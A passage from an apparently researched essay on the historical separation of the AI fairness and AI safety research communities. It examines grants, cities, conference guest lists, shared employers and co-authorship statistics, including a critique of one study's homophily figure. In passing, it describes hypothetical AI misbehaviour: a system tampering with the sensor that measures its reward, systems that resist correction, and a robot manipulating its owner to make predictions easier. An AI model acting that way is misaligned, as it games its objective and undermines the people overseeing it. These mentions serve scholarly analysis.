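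Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 awards is the best evidence that the category mattered. Staff thought nine of the technical and other projects were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and another four were particularly good for the growth of the field. They probably would not have funded six projects on policy and strategy, though they had looked at these only briefly and had low confidence in the judgment. They had also become warier of applicants who "nominally" addressed safety while continuing work they would have done anyway. A fairness researcher who presented a paper on lending as a contribution to value alignment might well have faced that objection.

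However, the review did not name the six projects, and there is no sign that any of them was about fairness. Some may have been studies of superintelligence. The review shows at most that Open Philanthropy had narrower interests than the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy made most of the large grants after 2015.

The ethics fund's stated terms set no comparable boundary. Its announcement included the question of what controls would "minimize AI's potential harm to society", which a safety researcher could have addressed. But the fund mostly did not invite applications. Etulain and colleagues describe 29 grants, worth about $8.1 million, that the fund's director and the two anchor institutions, Harvard and MIT, found through their own networks because they wanted to move quickly. An eligible safety researcher could have missed out simply because none of them had thought of him. The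 fund's open competition, held in 2019, was about AI and the news and awarded $750,000.

Open Philanthropy also gave money to people it knew, and was unusually open about it. When it announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Its staff saw existing relationships as an advantage because they would make it easier to talk.

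If both sets of donors chose people they already knew, each grant would have strengthened existing groups. Grants also paid for jobs and meetings. Russell's center had five years of support, and winners of the 2015 awards had organised or taken part in 87 workshops by the time of Open Philanthropy's review. The ethics fund helped pay for FAT/ML as it grew from a workshop into a conference. By 2018 a young researcher in either community could find a job, a supervisor and plenty of events to attend without meeting anyone from the other.

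This is a plausible account of how money prolonged the separation, and it fits the dates, but it has weak support from testimony. Nobody in these records describes a joint project that failed because neither kind of donor would fund it, and the Leverhulme Centre found money for work on both subjects.

### What grant lists leave out

Joint projects that failed to get funding might be hard to find, even if there were several. About 260 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and were turned down, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it could not share the rejected proposals. The list of winners doesn't show whether reviewers rejected several proposals about discrimination, and with them a chance to connect the two fields, or whether fairness researchers never applied.

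Grant records also leave out salaries, which may have mattered more than grants. Belfield quotes a *New York Times* report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Many of the 2015 awards ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A company that hired one new specialist could spend five to eight times as much a year as the Future of Life Institute spent on a typical project. When Google or Microsoft let an employee work on fairness or safety, her salary was a large contribution to that work that no foundation's website records.

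The sums also don't show who influenced the choice of grants. Open Philanthropy contributed about a sixth of the money for the 2015 awards and committed late in the process, but its adviser Amodei sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

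## Cities, guest lists and shared organisations

Donors gave to people they knew, and people tend to know others who live nearby. Geography might therefore have kept the communities apart before the large grants arrived. The usual version of this explanation is that safety researchers lived around San Francisco, fairness researchers lived in New York and Cambridge, and few of them met.

Transformer describes one such network. Safety researchers cluster in the Bay Area and London, and some of them live together, date each other and spend their time online together. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said he had to check out a stranger, whereas with someone he already knew "it's just so much easier". If both communities recruited like this before 2020, living in different cities could have kept them apart. But the article describes the field in the 2020s,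 so it is weak evidence about 2015.

### Where people worked

| Area | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | MIRI (about 2000), OpenAI (2015), Russell's center (2016) | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Google |
| New York | No major centre | Microsoft Research New York (2012), Data & Society (2013), AI Now Institute (2017) |
| Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts | Future of Life Institute (2014) | Researchers at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab, Algorithmic Justice League (2016) |
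| Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | Researchers at the university |
| Cambridge, England | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) | Leverhulme Centre (2016), which studied both subjects |
| London | Safety researchers at DeepMind (founded 2010) | DeepMind Ethics & Society (2017) |

The New York part of the claim is well supported, because the people who organised and attended the AI Now symposium in July 2016 were closely connected. Crawford worked for Microsoft and had a fellowship at New York University, which hosted the event. Microsoft's New York office wrote in *Recap* (2016) that it was "pleased and honored" to have her represent the company. Google's Open Research group, which Whittaker had founded, and Microsoft Research supported the symposium, according to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). Data & Society's *Artificial Intelligence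 Now* (2016) includes a message from the day before the symposium, in which someone at Data & Society offered colleagues spare tickets and promised panels "involving many members of the d&s network".

The Bay Area part is also partly right, since MIRI, OpenAI and Russell's center were all there. But much of the safety community was elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has biographies of 77 people at the Puerto Rico conference, including five from MIRI, five from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and four from DeepMind in London. Three of the host institute's five founders were at Boston-area universities, with Max Tegmark at MIT, Victoria Krakovna at Harvard and Meia Chita-Tegmark at Boston University.

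"Cambridge" is therefore a poor label for the fairness community, because the safety community was also present in both cities of that name. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Tegmark worked at the same university as Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. In Cambridge, England, the philosopher Huw Price helped to found a centre for research on existential risk. He then became involved with the Leverhulme Centre, whose staff worked on both present-day and future systems.

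Fairness researchers were not concentrated in New York either. Of the 65 people FAccT lists as organisers or programme committee members of the first FAT* conference, at least six had a post in New York City, and another six were at Stanford, Berkeley or a research institute in Berkeley. Nearly everyone else worked in places the claim doesn't mention, such as Cornell in upstate New York, Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, Copenhagen or Haifa. Gebru represented Microsoft's New York laboratory on the committee, but until 2017 she had been a student at Stanford, near Berkeley.

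### Distance inside each community

Researchers within each community also worked together across long distances. One of the papers in Friedler and Wilson (2018), in *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, is about software that tells police where to patrol and keeps sending them back to the same places because they find more crime where they are sent. Its five authors included Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College in Pennsylvania, Carlos Scheidegger of the University of Arizona and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University of Utah. Safety researchers in Oxford and Berkeley were even further apart, but they attended the same meetings and argued about the same problems.

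The main weakness of the geographical explanation is that distance alone can't explain why a fairness researcher at Berkeley wrote nothing with a safety researcher on the same campus, when a researcher in Utah could write with one in Pennsylvania. The explanation also has to assume that people hear about each other at meetings and then work together wherever they live. The guest lists of those meetings are therefore better evidence than where the researchers lived.

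### Who was invited

The names these lists share are informative, although the lists differ in kind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), the institute chose its guests, excluded journalists and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission. Its lists therefore show whom the organisers knew and who accepted. The comparable lists for FAT* and AIES name organisers and committee members, not everyone who attended.

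| | Asilomar 2017 | AIES 2018 organisers | FAT* 2018 organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico 2015 | 46 | 7 | 2 |
| Asilomar 2017 | | 12 | 2 |
| AIES 2018 organisers | | | 0 |

Well over half of the people at Puerto Rico went to the Future of Life Institute's next conference, at Asilomar in California. But only two people from either conference helped to run FAT* a year after Asilomar: the law professor Ryan Calo and Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher in Cambridge, England, who had both attended both. Nobody who wrote any of the 17 papers at FAT* had been at either conference.

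These numbers are consistent with two networks connected at a couple of points. They are weaker evidence of why the networks were separate, because an organiser who wants experts on fairness will naturally end up with a committee of fairness researchers. The lack of overlap between AIES and FAT* is more surprising, because the AIES organisers wanted a conference on both subjects and scheduled value alignment and bias in consecutive hours (AAAI/ACM 2018). The AIES organisers and programme committee included Russell, Krakovna, Price and nine others who had been at Asilomar, but nobody from the committees of FAT*, which met three weeks later. None of the 15 authors in the AIES session on bias and fairness had a paper at the first FAT*. The conferences had no sponsor in common either, although DeepMind sponsored AIES and its owner, Google, was among the funders of FAT* (FAT* 2018).

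AIES covered fairness, but mostly without the organisers of FAT*, the main fairness conference. Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems was an exception, since he was on the FAT* committee and had papers at both conferences. Weller was his co-author at AIES.

### Crawford and Whittaker at Asilomar

Scott Alexander wrote in 2017 that the Asilomar organisers had invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and given the subject plenty of time. He attended the conference and appears in the group photograph under his surname, Siskind. He was right about the invitations. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, identifies more than 150 participants, including Crawford and Whittaker as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Amodei.

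The second part is harder to confirm. Crawford spoke on a panel about AI and law on the last morning, with Calo, Sam Altman of OpenAI and two others. The session covered how to make laws, treaties and algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient". The whole of Saturday afternoon was devoted to superintelligence, and no session was about discrimination. Some participants may have discussed discrimination in the breakout sessions, whose topics Conn does not give.

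Crawford's presence as a speaker for the Future of Life Institute is interesting because she had been so dismissive two months earlier. In a festival magazine interview in November 2016, she said that fear of a dominating superintelligence was something that people who are "already very wealthy and generally white and male tend to worry about". *Why Equality and Social Impact Must Be Part of the A.I. Future* (Shepard, 2016), which published the interview, set her remark beside the institute's own open letter.

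This is evidence against the idea that public criticism stopped the two sides from meeting, and against a simple version of the geographical explanation, in which people would have worked together if only they had met. Crawford, Whittaker and the leading safety researchers spent several days in the same place, yet ten months later Crawford and Whittaker opened an institute in New York that stayed firmly on the fairness side. But a few days is not much time, and two people at a conference with 150 guests may not get to know each other any better.

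### Four workshops in four cities

The same officials were behind all four White House workshops in 2016, which could have brought the two groups together. But the workshops largely split the subjects by city, with law in Seattle, social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York.

The speakers were divided too, though not completely. Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) names Calo, Crawford, Oren Etzioni and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley among the speakers in Seattle. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows that the speakers in Pittsburgh a month later included Amodei, then at Google, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Anupam Datta, who studied discrimination in online advertising and later chaired a track at FAT*, spoke there the next day. Only Ed Felten, the White House official in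 charge of the series, appears both on that programme and in GeekWire's report from New York.

At the New York workshop, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard described Google advertisements that offered arrest records when someone searched for a name that "sounded" black. She had asked Google to change its system, but, she said, "They chose not to do so." Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, explained how an independent panel and strict British privacy rules governed his company's work with hospitals. Sweeney replied that he could start much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data".

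Suleyman was one of the few people who moved between these meetings, but he and Sweeney discussed medical records, not how to control advanced AI. A person can attend both communities' events without bringing either one's research problems to the other. Safety had no major centre in New York, but Bostrom, its best-known author, spoke there that October on governance in AI development, at a conference on the ethics of AI held by NYU (2016). The university had hosted Crawford and Whittaker's symposium three months earlier.

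### Google

A shared employer should remove many of the obstacles that geography is supposed to create. Colleagues can use the same computers, read the same internal mailing lists and get paid for a joint project without applying for a grant. Organisations that employed people from both communities are therefore natural experiments, but rough ones, because nobody assigned researchers to them at random. People who like working with both communities may choose these workplaces.

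By 2016 Hardt had left IBM for Google, where he worked that year on a paper about equality of opportunity. In the same year Amodei, Chris Olah and their colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The two papers have no author in common, which might suggest that sharing an employer did not bring the two communities together. But Amodei was at Google only briefly, and by January 2017 he was at OpenAI.

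Two years later, some of Google's researchers did write together, on interpretability, the study of how a trained system reaches its answers. In a 2018 paper, Hardt and Been Kim joined Julius Adebayo, Ian Goodfellow and two others to test "saliency maps", pictures meant to show which parts of an image a neural network relied on. They replaced what the network had learned with random numbers and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from some popular methods barely changed, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

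Someone auditing a biased system and someone checking an advanced one for hidden goals would both want to know this. But the paper hardly counts as a collaboration between the two communities. Hardt and Kim had helped to organise fairness events, while Goodfellow had been at Asilomar but was best known for work on generating images and on fooling classifiers. The paper shows that a large laboratory could produce work useful to both communities without anyone trying to reconcile them.

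### DeepMind

DeepMind had stronger connections to the safety community. Shane Legg, one of its founders, attended the Future of Life Institute's first two conferences, and Krakovna worked at DeepMind. In 2017 the company set up an Ethics & Society unit under Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, who had both been at Asilomar. A few months later the unit paid for the reception at AIES.

The company's researchers came close to a subject that joined fairness and safety. In 2018 Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam wrote about fairness using causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first influences the second. Suppose a university admits fewer women. Sex may influence the decision directly, which is unfair. It may also influence which department people apply to, and some departments turn away more applicants. Chiappa and Gillam wanted to remove the influence that runs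 along the unfair arrows and keep the rest.

Meanwhile, Tom Everitt and other safety researchers were using nearly the same diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. If an arrow runs from a system's action to the sensor that measures its success, and another from the sensor to its reward, the system may get more reward by tampering with the sensor.

In January 2020 Ryan Carey, who had presented a paper at AIES on systems that resist correction, joined Everitt, Legg and Eric Langlois in a paper that applied one set of rules for reading such diagrams to both fairness and safety. All four came from the safety side. In 2022 Carey and Everitt published a paper on unfair predictions with Chiappa and Carolyn Ashurst. One company had the mathematics by 2019, but people from both fields still took about three years to write about it together. That is not very long for research,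 and a delay doesn't show that the fields were closed to each other, but it does suggest that sharing an employer was not enough to bring them together quickly.

### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to work out good practice for the industry. Belfield counted more than 90 companies and non-profits among its members by early 2020. Data & Society and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute both belonged, so the Partnership brought together organisations that had few other reasons to talk.

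The Partnership divided much of its work by subject, with one working group on "safety-critical AI" and another on "fair, transparent, and accountable AI". In April 2019 it published a report on the fairness community's central example, risk scores in criminal courts. The report listed serious problems with using the scores to decide whom to detain before trial. That December two of its staff, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, released SafeLife, a simulated world in which researchers can test whether a learning system avoids needless damage while it does a task. Avoiding such damage was one of the problems in the 2016 safety agenda.

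Both came from one small organisation, and Eckersley, its research director, took an interest in each, yet they remained separate projects. Having a group for each subject is sensible in an organisation with 90 members, but it lets a safety researcher join and spend most of his time with other safety researchers. Much of the groups' work was private, so they may have influenced each other more than their publications suggest.

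### The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, England

The Leverhulme Centre did better at producing joint work. It shared a city and some staff with the older Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER (2017) calls the Leverhulme Centre a sister organisation. Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's director, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of CSER wrote a paper on the danger of describing AI development as a race. They presented it at AIES in 2018, a year before they published their argument for bridging near-term and long-term concerns.

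Prunkl and Whittlestone charted such institutions on two of their dimensions, capabilities and impacts. They put AI Now in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI covered a wide range of systems but mostly long-term effects, and the Leverhulme Centre covered much more of the chart. Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme Centre, so she was describing her own colleagues, but the centre's publications support her description.

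Weller was the centre's clearest link between the two communities. He held one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, so he gave a talk on value learning at the workshop before the main Asilomar conference, in the same session as Russell. In 2017 he published a paper on fairness with Gummadi and others. They asked whether each group would prefer its own treatment to another group's, instead of requiring equal outcomes. His AIES paper with Gummadi was about finding news posts that readers with opposing politics agree on.

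He also wrote with his colleagues at the centre. In 2019 Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Weller published *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, on whether anyone should try to build machines that reason about right and wrong. This was joint work, but mostly by philosophers. The Leverhulme Centre brought people together more often to discuss how AI should develop than to run experiments. Its founders wanted a mixed centre from the start, so its success owes something to their hiring as well as to the shared building.

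### Two supervisors at Berkeley

The closest technical collaboration took place at Berkeley, the supposed home of the safety community. Smitha Milli was a doctoral student there who had written a 2017 paper with Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Russell on whether a robot should always obey, given that people sometimes give orders against their own interests. Hardt had by then joined the Berkeley faculty. Milli had two papers at the 2019 FAT* conference, each co-written with Dragan and Hardt.

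One of the two, written with John Miller, is called *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. When people know how a classifier works, they change what it measures. Someone who wants a loan might open extra accounts to raise her credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. A bank that expects this can protect itself by demanding a higher score. Milli and her colleagues asked what that costs the people who would have repaid anyway. They defined the "social burden" of a classifier as the average cost that a qualified person must pay to get accepted:

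social burden = average of (cheapest change that wins acceptance), taken over qualified people

In an invented example, a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 600, and a reliable applicant has 620, so she spends nothing to qualify. The bank then raises its threshold to 650 because other applicants have learned to inflate their scores. It makes fewer bad loans, but the reliable applicant now has to gain 30 points. If each point costs her $10 in fees and effort, qualifying costs her $300. It costs $600 for an equally reliable applicant from a poorer neighbourhood, where each point costs $20.

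The problem resembles reward hacking, except that here people game a machine's score. Milli and her co-authors studied who is left worse off as a result, which is a fairness question. Given the shared problem in COMPAS, one might have expected such a paper years earlier.

Hardt and Dragan both had papers in the 2016 NIPS proceedings, but they began publishing together only after they became colleagues and shared a student, Milli. She could learn both sets of methods from them, and she needed papers to finish her doctorate. Crawford and Altman, by contrast, had no reason to produce anything together after their panel at Asilomar.

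The evidence from Berkeley supports only a much narrower version of the geographical explanation. Stanford, Google, MIRI and OpenAI were all within an hour or two of one another, but this did little to bring the two communities together. Working in the same department and sharing students seems to have mattered more. That conclusion is tentative, because it rests on a few papers that a less curious student than Milli might not have written.

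### Belfield's single community

Some people who worked close to both groups did not treat them as separate. In early 2020 Belfield surveyed six years of activism by what he called "the AI community". His list of groups founded by this community is ordered by date and does not separate fairness from safety. It includes FAT/ML, OpenAI, Russell's center, the Leverhulme Centre, the Algorithmic Justice League, DeepMind Ethics & Society and AI Now. He also described the risks of accidents and discrimination in a single sentence.

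Belfield also compared the AI community to an "epistemic community", a term from political science for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Nuclear physicists who campaigned for arms control are an example. He judged the AI community to be "quite coherent and certain of its aims in some respects", and thought this helped explain its political success.

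Belfield's evidence comes mostly from campaigns. He reports that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons that began in 2015, and that 3,000 Google employees signed another in 2018 against the company's work for the American military. But people can sign the same letter without having met. Belfield also defines the AI community to include anyone who would describe themselves as working on, with or in AI, as well as people who analyse or campaign on its effects. This definition would put the fairness and safety communities in the same group even if their members had never been in contact.

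Belfield was asking whether AI researchers could put pressure on companies and governments, and for that purpose their agreement on weapons mattered more than who wrote papers with whom. Where he worked may also have influenced his view. He was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, so the people he met in Cambridge, England, worked on both subjects. Somebody at MIRI or Data & Society would have had less reason to think of the two groups as one community.

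## Publication habits, citations and co-authorship

Writing a paper together takes much longer than signing an open letter, and it leaves a record that others can count. Counts of co-authored papers directly measure one part of the separation. Another possible cause of the separation is that fairness and safety researchers published in different places and so may not have read each other's work.

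### Where fairness researchers published

Fairness researchers first met at small workshops, and from 2018 the FAT* conference gave them their own peer-reviewed proceedings. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed 224 papers from the conference's first four years. It classed about 61% as science or engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or the arts, and 10% as law, with some papers in more than one class. Thirty-eight of the 224 were short abstracts, which authors could present and still publish in full elsewhere. This suited legal scholars and sociologists, whose careers depend on journals.

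Legal scholars could also publish in law reviews, where Barocas and Selbst's article on hiring appeared in 2016, two years after they posted a draft. Journalists supplied data as well as publicity. Laufer and colleagues found 75 papers that used a ready-made data set, about 13 of which used the COMPAS records that ProPublica's investigation had made famous.

### Where safety researchers published

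Safety researchers had no peer-reviewed conference of their own. Many wrote on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and, from 2018, on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. They also released institute reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review), such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI. It lists 92 formal papers on technical safety from 2019, 73 of them from organisations that work on the subject. With web posts, the total is at least 125. Informal writing must have been more common than these counts show, because Riedel and Deibel included a post only if people in the community had taken some notice of it.

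Some formal work also took years to reach a journal or conference. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but was not officially published until 2020.

MIRI went further and stopped sharing most of its new results. It announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research" in its *2018 Update* (November 2018) and confirmed in *2018 in review* (2019) that the policy covered its research overall. For 2020, Riedel and Deibel list some blog posts by MIRI researchers, but the only MIRI papers they found had appeared as preprints several years earlier.

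The two communities' publication habits differed, but they overlapped. Hadfield-Menell and Russell published on value alignment at NIPS in 2016, and Carey presented his paper on systems that resist correction at the AIES conference. Riedel and Deibel report that safety organisations produced 23 fewer formal technical papers in 2020 than in 2019, and that most of the drop was in conference papers, so these organisations must have had at least a dozen conference papers in 2019. Fairness researchers also posted drafts and wrote for newspapers.

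### Cause or consequence

Different publication habits could have kept people apart. Someone who searches conference proceedings will not find a forum post, and a graduate student who needs peer-reviewed papers to get a job gains little from writing forum posts. Some of the posts were also hard for outsiders to understand. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists a new post called "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well", whose title abbreviates the names of three theories of rational choice.

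The AI safety community's habit of publishing on forums is old enough to have contributed to the separation, since LessWrong opened five years before the first FAT/ML workshop. MIRI's secrecy and the Alignment Forum both date from 2018, too late to have caused it.

But these habits also look like results of other differences between the communities. Some fairness researchers came from legal scholarship, so they wrote for law reviews. Safety researchers had reason to expect a poor reception from reviewers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded AI safety as "very fringe". Researchers who expect this will naturally write for readers who already take their premise seriously.

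In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine-learning conferences. They said they didn't know how to write conference papers, they were too busy, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The last answer implies that the separation led to the publishing habit, rather than the reverse.

Safety researchers now often add that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety non-profit, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The complaint is reasonable in the 2020s but fits the earlier period badly. In 2016 Karnofsky was thinking about the next 20 years, and someone with that horizon could usually wait three months for a review.

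### Two workshops in 2019

If separate venues were the main obstacle, putting both subjects on one programme should have helped. Organisers tried it twice in 2019.

The first attempt to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety was a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, lists this among the workshop's main goals. She and her fellow organisers put fairness under "specification", the problem of defining what a system is for, alongside reward hacking. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, five were about long-term safety, two were about fairness, and fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to fool a classifier.

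Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, so the accepted papers largely reflected who submitted, and probably not the reviewers' preferences. One panel did ask for more work on formal definitions of fairness, with help from social scientists. Participants also warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not work for a long-term one, even where the problems look alike.

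The second attempt was a NeurIPS workshop on fairness, ethics and safety, held on 13 December. Whittaker had a 45-minute interview to herself, but none of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was on the schedule. The workshop seems to have attracted few prominent safety researchers. An earlier workshop, which had safety researchers among its organisers, had attracted few fairness papers.

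In Minding the Gap's *Workshop Summary*, the NeurIPS organisers blamed the difficulty of collaboration on different disciplines and "a high degree of linguistic slippage", meaning that people used the same words in different senses. Their explanation dates from the period itself and concerns language more than venues.

The two communities also used different terms for similar problems. In a paper at the ICLR workshop, Krueger and his colleagues used "self-induced distributional shift" for what happens when a system makes its own task easier by changing the world. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake him early, because his answer is then easier to guess. At FAT* the year before, Friedler and her co-authors had used the term "runaway feedback loop" for the policing software that keeps sending patrols back to the same places.

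In both cases a prediction changes the thing it predicts. An important difference is that the robot, unlike the policing software, has an incentive to cause the change. Still, someone who searched for one paper's phrase would probably have missed the other paper.

### What 83.1% means

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller made the largest count of joint papers. They searched 102,329 papers, published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442.

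Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, based on all of their papers combined. Their co-authorship network included only people with at least two papers.

| | Papers | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
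| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Their main measure was homophily, the share of co-author links that join two members of the same group. They put it at 83.1%, and the 2026 proceedings version still includes the claim that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

To judge this number, one needs to know what random pairing would give. Leave out the mixed authors for a moment. Of the remaining 2,236 people, 55.1% are pure safety and 44.9% are pure ethics. If they chose co-authors at random, the share of pairs from the same group would be:

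0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.505

About half of all links would therefore stay inside a group even if nobody considered group membership. The 83.1% figure is about two thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation, which is a large effect but smaller than "over four out of every five" suggests.

The mixed authors make the figure harder to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but this conflicts with their own definitions. A pure safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none that matches a safety keyword. Every paper in the collection matches at least one keyword from the two lists, so a paper written by one author of each kind would mean that at least one of them was no longer pure. Pure safety and pure ethics authors can therefore never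 be co-authors in these data, and homophily among them would be 100% by definition.

The other percentages help to show what happened. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links across the divide, there must then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

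(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

This reproduces the headline figure exactly and leaves no links for a third group. Pure authors cannot account for the 100 links across the divide, so Roytburg and Miller must have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics researchers, presumably according to which keywords they matched more often. The chance level hardly changes, because the links divide about 55% to 45% between the groups. But the 83.1% should be read as a measure of which field people lean towards, because about half of the regular authors had used both vocabularies.

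### A harder baseline

Random pairing is also too weak a baseline, because Roytburg and Miller labelled people by their papers, and co-authors share papers. Co-authors would have the same label more often than random pairs even in a field with no communities, for example if everybody wrote two papers, each with a different partner, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. In this example, another coin toss labels anyone with one paper of each kind.

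Now take two people who wrote a safety paper together. Each has a three in four chance of the label "safety", because the other paper is about safety half the time, and when it isn't, the toss still gives "safety" half the time. The chance that both have the same label is:

(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

Homophily in this field is 62.5%, even though nobody in it prefers some co-authors over others. It would be higher if the same people wrote several papers together, as research groups do. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the links, and found that chance could not explain it. Both procedures break the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so they cannot detect homophily that arises without any preference. Some of the gap between 50% and 83% therefore comes from the method, and the published numbers don't show how much.

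Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "explainability" and "interpretability", but fairness researchers had written about explaining automated decisions since the FAT/ML workshops. A paper on explaining to applicants why a bank refused them a loan could therefore count as mixed, or even as pure safety.

### How far apart the authors were

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate one author from another through chains of co-authors. Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are at most two steps apart. The numbers below are the shares of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

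| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps the mixed pairs are the least connected, as one would expect of separate communities. At five steps, however, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Roytburg and Miller correctly stress that the five-step figure for mixed pairs, 16.9%, is below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but the figure for two ethics authors is lower still. The ethics side may be more a loose collection of groups than a closed camp, which would fit a field that includes lawyers, sociologists and specialists in language software.

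Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the field labels, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Prominent researchers connect most of this network, so any two groups drawn from it would depend on them almost as much.

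Roytburg and Miller's study allows a rough check on whether publication habits kept the two communities apart. It left out preprints and blog posts, so everybody in its data publishes at peer-reviewed conferences. If the communities had been separate mainly because one used forums and the other used conferences, the separation should have mostly disappeared among these people. Some separation remained, even allowing for the flaws in the measure. The check is only rough because people who publish at conferences can still go to different ones, and because the data all come from after 2019.

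### Subjects that grew more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of papers in the two fields, regardless of who wrote them. Their ethics collection contains all 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT since both conferences began in 2018. Safety had no equivalent conference, so they combined an existing collection of 383 papers with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which rarely include usable information about authors and dates.

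Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then used the lists to measure how similar each year's ethics and safety papers were. The similarity grew over time, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. They suggest that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent increase by making everyone's prose more alike.

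A rise from 2018 implies that the two literatures had less in common in 2018 and 2019 than later. However, the starting point is weak evidence, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh discuss the trend without giving a number for either year, and the first FAT* conference contributes only 17 papers.

They also count every paper at AIES as ethics, including Carey's safety paper. Papers like his would make the two fields look more alike in 2018 than the communities were.

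The two studies are compatible because Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research subjects. Once both communities were studying the same large language models, their abstracts could grow more alike even if they wrote no new papers together.

### Citations

Citations can show influence between researchers who have never written together. Laufer and colleagues built a network from the FAccT papers of 2018 to 2021, the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, and used an algorithm to find clusters of work with many citations in common. The ten largest clusters include fairness in machine learning, explainability, privacy, recommender systems, racial disparities, and bias in images and language, but not AI safety.

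One of the ten clusters is about "strategic responses" to classifiers, the subject that linked the two communities in Milli's paper with Hardt and Dragan. But the most common words in the cluster's titles include "signaling", a term from economics, and its most-cited paper is an earlier one by Hardt. Fairness researchers seem to have come to the subject mostly through economics.

Laufer and colleagues had incomplete citation data from both databases. A small group of safety papers could also sit inside the explainability cluster or just below the top ten. Half of the four years they studied fall after 2019. Still, of these studies, theirs comes closest to covering the period, and if fairness researchers had often cited safety work, that work should probably have been visible in the results.

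In the same study, Laufer and colleagues classed 17% of the FAccT papers under "long-term impact", and the most common subject in that class was trust and disinformation. A safety researcher would have expected a class with that name to cover quite different subjects.

### Why no existing count covers 2014 to 2019

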